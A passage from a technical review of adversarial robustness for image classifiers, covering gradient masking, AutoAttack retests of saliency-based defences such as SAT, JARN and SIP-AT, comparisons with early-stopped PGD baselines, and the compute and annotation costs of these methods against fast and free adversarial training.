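Croce and Hein found this problem in a published CIFAR-10 defence. Nearly every entry of its gradient was zero, and PGD was ineffective until they divided the network's scores by a constant. The network had 79.7% accuracy against an improved version of PGD with the cross-entropy loss, but 40.2% against a set of more varied attacks.

A loss on input gradients can cause masking in another way. It trains the network's gradient at the clean image, which is where the attack starts, but doesn't directly train the position of the border between classes. Suppose that changing one pixel by $t$ gives the true class a lead of

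$$0.5 - 20t + 0.01\sin(2100t).$$

The last term is a ripple that never changes the lead by more than 0.01, but its slope of 21 at $t = 0$ changes the total slope there from −20 to +1. Raising the pixel by 8/255 lowers the lead to −0.13 and fools the network, but an attacker following the gradient at the clean image lowers the pixel instead. PGD with steps of 2/255 lowers it once, reaches a point where the slope is about −35, and steps back to where it started. It repeats these two steps for as long as it runs.

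A ripple this small can give the gradient almost any value without moving the border much, so a network could match a target saliency map and still be fragile. In this example, a random start would usually get PGD out of the loop, and an attack that only compares scores would avoid it. Real networks may not learn such ripples, but a method with a loss on gradients needs a test that would detect them. SAT has no such loss, so this risk doesn't apply to it.

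### AutoAttack and the retest of JARN

Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack because researchers had to tune PGD for each defence and often tuned it badly. With a fixed step size, the loss stops rising after a few steps, so a longer attack isn't necessarily stronger. The near-identical PGD-20 and PGD-40 scores that Mangla and colleagues report for SAT are therefore weak evidence that no stronger attack exists.

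AutoAttack runs four attacks with fixed settings, and an image counts as correctly classified only if it survives all of them:

- APGD with the cross-entropy loss takes 100 steps. It starts with a step size of twice the budget, halves it when progress stalls, and then restarts from the best point so far.
- APGD with a second loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR), aims at nine rival classes in turn.
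- FAB looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, using a linear approximation of the border.
- Square Attack uses no gradients. It tries up to 5,000 random changes and keeps those that help.

The basic form of the DLR loss is

$$-\frac{\Phi^y(x)-\max_{j\neq y}\Phi^j(x)}{\Phi^{(1)}(x)-\Phi^{(3)}(x)},$$

where $\Phi^{(1)}$ and $\Phi^{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. With scores of 5, 4 and 1, and the true class in first place, the loss is −0.25. Multiplying all the scores by 200 leaves it at −0.25, so large scores can't make its gradient vanish in the way described above.

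Croce and Hein applied AutoAttack to 49 networks without random components. For all but one, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported. The drop exceeded 10 points for 13 networks and 30 points for 8.

One of the 49 was JARN, which Chan and colleagues trained to have gradients that look like images. The table compares it with two PGD-trained networks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, in percent:

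| Test | JARN | PGD, Mądry and colleagues | PGD, Rice and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 93.79 | 87.14 | 85.34 |
| Originally reported | 15.5 | 47.04 | 58 |
| APGD, cross-entropy | 2.06 | 44.75 | 57.00 |
| APGD, DLR | 0.53 | 44.28 | 53.43 |
| FAB | 58.13 | 44.75 | 53.83 |
| Square Attack | 71.43 | 53.10 | 61.37 |
| All four | 0.26 | 44.04 | 53.42 |

JARN has almost no robustness at this budget. Its original score of 15.5% seems to come mostly from a weak attack rather than masked gradients, because APGD with the ordinary loss already reduces it to 2.06%. Masking usually makes gradient attacks fail while Square Attack succeeds, and here the opposite happened. But FAB, which also uses gradients, did badly, so JARN's gradients may still weaken some attacks.

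The comparison by Sarkar and colleagues lists 0.26% for JARN combined with one-step attacks, but that figure almost certainly belongs to plain JARN, because the clean accuracy and original score in the retest match that version. The robustness of the combination under AutoAttack remains unknown.

Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimum test. A defence can still fall to an adaptive attack designed specifically for it.

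### How the saliency methods were tested

The table lists the tests behind the main robustness results, and whether the PGD baseline used its best checkpoint.

| Method | Attack | Budget | AutoAttack or adaptive attack | Best PGD checkpoint? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT (Mangla and colleagues) | PGD-5; also PGD-20 and PGD-40 on CIFAR-100 | 1/255 to 4/255 | Neither | Not stated |
| JARN (Chan and colleagues) | PGD-5 to PGD-20 | 8/255 | AutoAttack, in a later retest | Unconfirmed |
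| IGAM (Chan, Tay and Ong) | PGD-10 to PGD-100 | 8/255 | Neither | Unconfirmed |
| Interpretation Regularization (Noack and colleagues) | PGD-40 | 4/255 and 8/255 | Neither | Unconfirmed |
| Heatmap matching (Li, Feng and colleagues) | PGD-7 to PGD-100, C&W | 8/255 | Neither | Unconfirmed |
| Shrinking maps (Sarkar and colleagues) | PGD-20 | 8/255 | AutoAttack | Unconfirmed |
| Aligned gradients (Ganz and colleagues) | AutoAttack | 8/255 | AutoAttack | Unconfirmed |
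| Adv-GSCT (Li, Shen and colleagues) | Not stated in abstract | Not stated in abstract | Not stated in abstract | Not stated in abstract |
| Box penalty (KC and Zhang) | FGSM | Up to 51/255 | Neither | No PGD baseline |
| ASGT (Guesmi and colleagues) | PGD, number of steps not stated | 51/255 on MNIST | Neither | No PGD baseline |
| PART (Zhang, Liu and colleagues) | AutoAttack | 8/255 | Both | Unconfirmed |
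| SIP-AT (Redgrave and Czajka) | AutoAttack | 1/255 to 8/255 | AutoAttack | Not stated |

JARN, IGAM and Interpretation Regularization date from 2019, before either AutoAttack or the paper on robust overfitting.

The robust accuracies reported in SAT depend heavily on the attack. On CIFAR-100 at 4/255, the student trained with guided backpropagation maps from a PGD-trained ResNet-10 scored 37.9% under the attack used in TRADES, but only 4.2% under PGD-5. The network trained on uniform noise scored 37.8% and 3.2%, so both would have looked fairly robust if tested only with the first attack.

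### Comparing the methods with a stronger PGD baseline

Four of these studies compare their method with a PGD network that scores about 45.9% under PGD-20 on CIFAR-10, nearly the same as the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues published in 2017. The table also compares the methods with the 57.7% from Rice and colleagues' best checkpoint.

| Method | PGD-20 | Lead over 45.9% | Lead over 57.7% |
|---|---|---|---|
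| IGAM, Tiny ImageNet teacher with interpolation | 45.1% | −0.8 | −12.6 |
| JARN with one-step attacks | 46.7% | +0.8 | −11.0 |
| Heatmap matching | 53.0% | +7.1 | −4.7 |
| Shrinking maps | 59.6% | +13.7 | +1.9 |

Only the method of Sarkar and colleagues stays ahead of PGD training with early stopping. Its lead under AutoAttack shrinks from 10.7 points to 1.3 when the baseline is the best PGD checkpoint, though its clean accuracy is still about 5 points higher. The networks and attack settings are not identical, so a difference of one or two points means little. The saliency methods might also gain from early stopping, and a fair experiment would apply it to them as well as to PGD training.

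SAT's baselines are weak too. On CIFAR-100, Mangla and colleagues' PGD-trained ResNet-34 scored 31.0% under PGD-5 at 4/255. Rice and colleagues' best checkpoint scored nearly as high, 28.1%, with a smaller network and against a stronger attack, PGD-10 at 8/255.

Redgrave and Czajka's PGD-trained ResNet-18 is the most unusual baseline, scoring 28.40% under AutoAttack. The next table compares their baselines with other results for the same or similar networks, all under AutoAttack at 8/255 except the original TRADES network, which was tested with a slightly smaller budget of 0.031.

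| Dataset and network | Training | Source | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | PGD | Redgrave and Czajka | 74.39% | 28.40% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | PGD | Ganz and colleagues | 82.49% | 37.59% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | PGD | Zhang, Liu and colleagues | 82.58% | 41.63% |
| CIFAR-10, wide ResNet | PGD | Redgrave and Czajka | 83.85% | 45.52% |
| CIFAR-10, wide ResNet | PGD, best checkpoint | Rice and colleagues | 85.34% | 53.42% |
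| CIFAR-10, wide ResNet | TRADES | Redgrave and Czajka | 78.43% | 26.74% |
| CIFAR-10, wide ResNet | TRADES | Original network, tested by Croce and Hein | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | PGD | Redgrave and Czajka | 53.98% | 14.76% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | PGD, best checkpoint | Rice and colleagues | 53.83% | 18.95% |

Even the 41.63% is probably well below what PGD training can achieve on a ResNet-18. Rice and colleagues' best pre-activation ResNet-18 scored 53.3% under PGD-10. AutoAttack lowered their wide network's score by 3 to 5 points, and a similar drop for the ResNet-18 would leave about 49%, which is about 14 points above SIP-AT's score on this architecture.

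Robust overfitting alone can't explain the 28.40%, because this baseline's clean accuracy is also 8 points below that of the other two ResNet-18 networks, and robust overfitting barely affected clean accuracy in Rice and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments. Random variation is also an unlikely explanation, because the five runs differed very little. Redgrave and Czajka started with a learning rate of 0.01, a tenth of the rate Rice and colleagues usually used. They also don't mention randomly cropping or flipping the training images, which could affect both clean and robust accuracy.

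The paper's TRADES result suggests a problem with the training settings too, since the original TRADES network is twice as robust. On the wide ResNet, SIP-AT's clean accuracy is 0.7 points higher than the early-stopped PGD network's, but its robust accuracy is 17 points lower. On CIFAR-100, where the baseline is closer to published results, SIP-AT's clean accuracy is 5 points higher than the early-stopped network's, but its accuracy under AutoAttack is 7 points lower.

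The gains from PART are easier to interpret because Zhang, Liu and colleagues added it to PGD training under the same settings. But its gain of 0.1 points under AutoAttack is tiny compared with the roughly 7-point gap between their PGD baseline and the estimate for an early-stopped network.

### What produces the highest robust accuracy?

Early-stopped PGD training was among the best defences when AutoAttack appeared in 2020. According to an April 2020 note in Rice and colleagues' code repository, their CIFAR-10 network ranked fifth overall and first among defences that used no additional data.

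Most of the later progress has come from more data and better or larger networks, as results on RobustBench show. This public leaderboard tests defences with AutoAttack, and *Initial Query*, a log of a language-model test, contains a copy of its CIFAR-10 table from about 2024. The top two networks in that copy had robust accuracies of 71.07% and 70.69% at 8/255, with clean accuracies just above 93%. Both were trained on an additional 50 million synthetic images, a thousand times the size of the CIFAR-10 training set. The first came from a study of network architecture and the second from *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*. Newer entries may have overtaken both.

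Neither result is attributed to saliency maps. The most robust saliency method in the comparisons above, from Sarkar and colleagues, reached 54.7% under AutoAttack. The gap of about 16 points reflects extra data and larger networks as well as the training method, so it doesn't show that saliency is useless. Adding a saliency term to one of the leading training recipes would be a more informative test.

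On ImageNet, Croce and Hein measured 27.6% robust accuracy at 4/255 for a PGD-trained network in 2020. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained a Swin Transformer with PGD in 2024, and it reached 56.1%. Neither network was trained with a saliency map.

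## What do these methods cost?

A training step of SAT takes about as much compute as a step of ordinary training, because SAT runs no attack. Much of that saving disappears once you count longer training, the teacher that supplies the maps, or the work of the people who draw the boxes. Single-step adversarial training also takes little compute, and it needs neither maps nor boxes.

### Counting passes

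Most training time goes into passes, in which the network processes a batch of images forwards to get its outputs and then backwards to get the gradients. Ordinary training takes one pass per step. PGD-5 training takes six, of which five build the perturbation and one updates the weights. SAT with ready-made maps takes one, because it only adds a stored pattern to the image.

PGD-SAT chooses at random between the two kinds of perturbation. If it picks each half the time, it averages 3.5 passes, or 58% of the work of PGD-5 training. Mangla and colleagues timed an epoch of each method over ten trials and found that PGD-SAT took about 50–70% as long as PGD training, which fits the count. (An attack step can skip the gradients of the weights, so it is roughly a third cheaper than a full pass. Allowing for this changes the estimate to 62%.)

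The same count for the other methods gives these estimates:

| Method | Passes per training step |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1 |
| SAT, ready-made maps | 1 |
| Single-step adversarial training | 2 |
| Gradient matching, ready-made targets | 2 to 3 |
| Saliency-guided training | 3 |
| PGD-SAT with PGD-5 | 3.5 |
| SGA | 4 |
| ASGT | 5 |
| PGD-5 training | 6 |
| PGD-10 training | 11 |
| SIP-AT with PGD-10, ready-made maps | 11 |
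| PART with PGD-10 | 12 |
| EGAT with PGD-10 | 13 |

The masking methods differ in how many versions of the image they process. Saliency-guided training needs one pass to rank the pixels, then updates the weights on the original and the masked copy. SGA adds a one-step attack on the masked copy. ASGT updates the weights on three versions of the image.

Passes are harder to count for gradient matching because it differentiates twice. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues estimate that training with their gradient-size penalty takes 60% as much compute as PGD-3 training, which is equivalent to 2.4 passes. Recomputing the teacher's gradient at each step requires one more pass through the teacher, and a discriminator adds some computation.

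### Where the clock disagrees with the count

Zhang, Liu and colleagues found that PART took 76% longer than PGD-10 training on CIFAR-10. On two A100 processors, PART took 2 hours 11 minutes and PGD-10 took 1 hour 15 minutes. Counting passes would suggest an increase of only about 7%, because PART's Grad-CAM mask takes at most one extra pass, and only after the first 20 of 80 epochs.

Over the 60 epochs that use masks, the extra time averages 56 seconds per epoch, as long as an entire epoch of PGD-10 training. The pseudocode computes the mask only once per image, so the extra time probably comes from inefficient code rather than the method itself. If computing the masks accounts for all the extra time, updating them every ten epochs should cut it to about 8%. Memory use rose by only 7%.

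Chen and colleagues report in one sentence that EGAT raises robust accuracy by 37 points and training time per epoch by 16%. The accuracy gain is over methods that don't train on PGD attacks, and EGAT should take several times as long as those methods if it uses ten attack steps in training. Compared with PGD-10 training, however, it would need 13 passes instead of 11, or 18% more. The 16% is therefore plausible as the increase from adding explanations to PGD training, but not from adding both explanations and attacks to ordinary training.

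### More epochs and stored maps

Total computation, not time per epoch, is the right measure when methods train for different numbers of epochs. Mangla and colleagues trained SAT for 200 epochs and their PGD baseline for 100. SAT therefore needs 200 passes per training image in total and PGD-5 training needs 600, so SAT takes a third of the computation overall, compared with a sixth per epoch. If PGD-SAT also ran for 200 epochs, it needed 700 passes per image, 17% more than PGD-5 training, even though it was meant to be faster.

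The maps take little storage for small images. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 colour values each, so storing one sign per value takes about 19 megabytes. For ImageNet at the usual 224 by 224 pixels, the signs take about 24 gigabytes and full-precision maps take about 770 gigabytes. The developer also has to crop and flip each map in the same way as its image.

### When does a teacher pay for itself?

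Mangla and colleagues' timings exclude the time needed to produce the saliency maps. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a teacher model has to produce them, and the fine maps that helped on CIFAR-10 came mostly from teachers trained with PGD. SIP-AT's computed maps also require an adversarially trained teacher.

Let $T$ be the cost of training the teacher and computing its maps, $P$ the cost of training one network with PGD, and $S$ the cost of training one student. Training $n$ students is cheaper than training $n$ networks with PGD when

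$$T + nS < nP, \quad\text{or}\quad n > \frac{T}{P-S}.$$

For SAT with a PGD-trained teacher of the same size as the student, $T$ is about 601 passes per image, including one to compute the map. With $P = 600$ and $S = 200$, the formula gives $n > 1.5$, so SAT takes less total compute than PGD training once two students share the teacher. With a much smaller teacher, one student can be enough. SmoothGrad maps take more passes because they average the gradients of many noisy copies of each image. With 50 copies, $T$ rises to 650, and two students are still enough.

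A developer who has trained a PGD teacher the same size as the SAT student already has a far more robust network than the student will be. This comparison ignores that difference by treating the two networks as equally useful.

The calculation makes more sense for the method of Sarkar and colleagues, whose student was more robust than its teacher. Seven-step PGD needs 8 passes per training step and gradient matching about 3, so if teacher and student train for equally long, training a teacher and two students takes less computation than training two networks with PGD. In SIP-AT, each student takes as much computation to train as a PGD-trained network, so using a teacher never saves any. Redgrave and Czajka used a WideResNet-34 teacher even for their ResNet-18 students, so the teacher needed much more computation than the student. They describe the implementation costs as similar to those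 of other adversarial training methods, but give no training times.

Developers can download robust networks for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, which reduces $T$ to almost nothing. For a new dataset, such as a set of X-rays, they would usually have to train their own network.

### What would it cost to draw the boxes?

Chen and colleagues call annotation expensive without giving times, but dataset builders have published some. In *Extreme clicking for efficient object annotation* (2017), Papadopoulos, Uijlings and colleagues reported that drawing a high-quality bounding box the conventional way takes 35 seconds. Their technique, in which annotators click on the object's top, bottom, leftmost and rightmost points, took 7 seconds. In *Microsoft COCO* (2014), Lin, Maire and colleagues reported 22 hours per 1,000 masks, or 79 seconds each. In *Segment Anything* (2023), Kirillov, Mintun and colleagues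 cut this to 14 seconds by having a segmentation model propose masks for people to correct.

The table scales these times to 100,000 images, the size of the Tiny ImageNet training set, assuming one object per image and a wage of $15 an hour.

| Annotation | Seconds each | Hours in total | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box, conventional | 35 | 972 | $14,600 |
| Box, four clicks | 7 | 194 | $2,900 |
| Mask, by hand | 79 | 2,200 | $33,000 |
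| Mask, model-assisted | 14 | 389 | $5,800 |

These annotations cost much more than the attack they replace. The PGD-10 run that Zhang, Liu and colleagues timed used about 2.5 processor-hours. Tiny ImageNet has twice as many images, each with four times as many pixels, so a similar run would take about 20 processor-hours, or $100 at a generous $5 an hour. Even the cheapest boxes cost almost 30 times as much. At 224 by 224 pixels, the same scaling gives about 240 processor-hours and $1,200, still less than half the price of the boxes. Drawing boxes to avoid PGD is therefore not worth the money unless the developer trains many networks or needs the boxes for something else.

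Automatic segmentation can now produce object masks for ordinary photographs quickly and cheaply. At a tenth of a second per image, a model would process 100,000 images in under three hours. Newer models accept a class name as a prompt, and a classification dataset already has one for every image. Masks for tiny CIFAR images and unusual medical scans may still need checking by hand.

Cheap masks don't make SAT more effective, however, and boxes gave it little or no advantage over random noise.

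### "Free" adversarial training

A backward pass can produce the gradients for the weights and the image together, but each attack step in PGD training uses only the image gradient. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019) introduces "free" training, which uses both. It repeats each batch several times, updating the weights and the perturbation with a single backward pass on each repeat. The next batch then starts from the perturbation left by the previous one.

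To keep the total work the same as in ordinary training, the developer divides the number of epochs by the number of repeats. In *SORA*'s comparison, for example, free training repeats each batch eight times and runs for 10 epochs, for a total of 80 passes per image.

Shafahi and colleagues reported robustness comparable to PGD training on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, at 7 to 30 times the speed of other strong methods. On ImageNet, they trained a network in two days on four P100 processors, and it kept 40% accuracy under PGD attacks. *Defense That Attacks* (2025), a study of how well attacks computed on robust networks transfer to other networks, uses their method instead of PGD training to save time.

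*Fast is better than free* (2020) points out that "free" adversarial training still took more than 10 hours to train the CIFAR-10 network, whereas ordinary training takes minutes.

### One step, and how it fails

*Fast is better than free* returned to the one-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues and added a random starting point. With a faster learning-rate schedule and lower-precision arithmetic, this trained a CIFAR-10 network to about 45% robust accuracy at 8/255 in six minutes.

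Training with one-step attacks can cause catastrophic overfitting, in which a network suddenly loses all its robustness to multi-step attacks. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) reports this in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with one-step attacks and no random start. Around epoch 23, the network's accuracy under PGD, a multi-step attack, fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while its accuracy under the one-step attack rose from 43.5% to 86.7%. A developer who monitored only the one-step attack would have seen a large improvement and missed the failure.

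A one-step attack finds the worst perturbation only if the gradient stays the same throughout the budget. Suppose that changing a pixel by $t$ gives the true class a lead of $1 - 120t + 3000t^2$. The one-step attack moves the full 8/255 and leaves a lead of 0.19, so the network still classifies the image correctly. A change of only 5/255 gives a lead of −0.20 and causes a misclassification, but training on the full step never includes this smaller change. In the real network, the cosine between the gradient at an image and at a randomly perturbed copy fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within one epoch.

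A random start delays the collapse without removing its cause. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) reported that the collapse came at epoch 70 with a random start instead of epoch 20. Andriushchenko and Flammarion showed that the random start helps mainly by shortening the average perturbation. With early stopping, training with the plain one-step attack gave 36.4% robust accuracy at 8/255, adding a random start gave 45.6%, and only shortening the step to 7/255 gave 45.4%. PGD-10 training reached 50.5%.

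The risk depends on the perturbation budget. With the recommended settings, the random-start version worked up to 9/255 on CIFAR-10, but its robust accuracy dropped to 0% at 10/255. Free training and PGD-2 training also failed, at larger budgets. Up to 6/255, all the methods were about equally robust, including training with the plain one-step attack, which takes the least compute. Mangla and colleagues tested SAT against PGD attacks only up to 4/255, which is within the range where plain one-step training did about as well as PGD-10.

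There are several remedies:

- Early stopping of training keeps a checkpoint from before the collapse, but often at a considerable cost in clean accuracy.
- *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) switched to PGD for a few batches whenever the network collapsed. The network recovered each time, even without random starts.
- GradAlign, from Andriushchenko and Flammarion, adds the loss term $1-\cos\big(\nabla_x\mathcal{L}(x),\nabla_x\mathcal{L}(x+\eta)\big)$, where $\eta$ is random noise. It prevented the collapse even at 16/255, but made training three times slower than plain one-step training, or about as slow as PGD-5.

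GradAlign is in effect a saliency method. It trains the network to produce the same gradient map for an image and a noisy copy, much like the consistency terms that compare clean and attacked images. It needs no teacher or annotation, and its map doesn't have to show the object.

Fast training has not fully solved catastrophic overfitting. *SORA*, from June 2026, still includes plain one-step training as a baseline to test whether other methods overcome it. But the gap between fast training and PGD can be small when training doesn't collapse, as *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* found on Tiny ImageNet in 2026.

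The total work for networks trained on CIFAR-10 shows how hard it is for SAT to compete:

| Training run | Epochs | Passes per image |
|---|---|---|
| One step, random start (Andriushchenko and Flammarion) | 30 | 60 |
| Free training (*SORA*) | 10, with 8 repeats | 80 |
| SAT, ready-made maps (Mangla and colleagues) | 200 | 200 |
| PGD-10 (Andriushchenko and Flammarion) | 30 | 330 |
| PGD-5 (Mangla and colleagues) | 100 | 600 |
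| SAT, including a PGD-trained teacher of the same size | 100 + 200 | 801 |

One-step training takes less than a third of the compute that SAT does, even when the maps take no compute to produce. Much of the difference comes from one-step training's shorter schedules. SAT might also work with fewer epochs, but its student models would still be much less robust than models from one-step training.

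### Starting with ordinary training

Another shortcut is to skip the attack early in training. PGD perturbations look random at that stage, as Mangla and colleagues observed, so computing them carefully may be a waste. *Improving the Affordability of Robustness Training for DNNs* (Gupta, Dube and Verma, 2020) replaced the initial phase of PGD training with ordinary training and reported training up to 2.5 times faster with comparable or better accuracy. If half of 100 epochs are ordinary and the rest use PGD-10, the total is 600 passes per image, compared with 1,100 if every epoch uses PGD-10.

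This uses the same observation as SAT's random phase, but the network is still trained on real attacks later, when they matter most. Developers can also save time by using no more attack steps than necessary. When Zhang, Liu and colleagues increased the steps in PART's training attack from 10 to 60, the work grew about fivefold, but accuracy under AutoAttack rose only from 41.74% to 41.91%.

### The price in clean accuracy

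Saliency methods often recover some of the clean accuracy that PGD training loses, but rarely all of it. The table shows how many percentage points of clean accuracy each method lost in Redgrave and Czajka's experiments, compared with ordinary training. SIP-AT used computed maps.

| Dataset | Network | Ordinary training | Lost with PGD | Lost with SIP-AT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 91.7% | 17.3 | 9.3 |
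| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-34 | 93.6% | 9.7 | 7.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 70.9% | 16.9 | 11.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | WideResNet-34 | 74.7% | 17.3 | 10.7 |
| CUB-200-2011 | ResNet-50 | 73.7% | 39.1 | 16.5 |
| CUB-200-2011 | DenseNet-121 | 76.9% | 39.4 | 13.6 |

SIP-AT recovers between 23% and 66% of the loss. It recovers the largest share on the bird photographs, where the PGD baseline is extremely poor and SIP-AT is barely robust at 8/255. The networks that Ganz and colleagues trained without attacks, to have aligned gradients, also lost 12 to 15 points on CIFAR-10, more than their PGD-trained network did.

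### More settings to tune

Every method also requires choices that PGD training doesn't. With SAT, the developer chooses the perturbation size, how fast the noise fades, the kind of map, and the teacher's architecture and training. PART adds the lower budget, the length of the initial phase without masks, and how often to update the masks. EGAT adds four loss weights.

Tuning these methods takes extra training runs. Trying every combination of three noise schedules and three perturbation sizes for SAT takes nine runs, or 1,800 passes per image, three times as many as one PGD-5 run. Trying every combination of three values for each of EGAT's four weights would take 81 runs. Zhang, Liu and colleagues avoided a search by fixing PART's lower budget at 1/255 below the full one, because adversarial training took too much computation to repeat for every candidate value.
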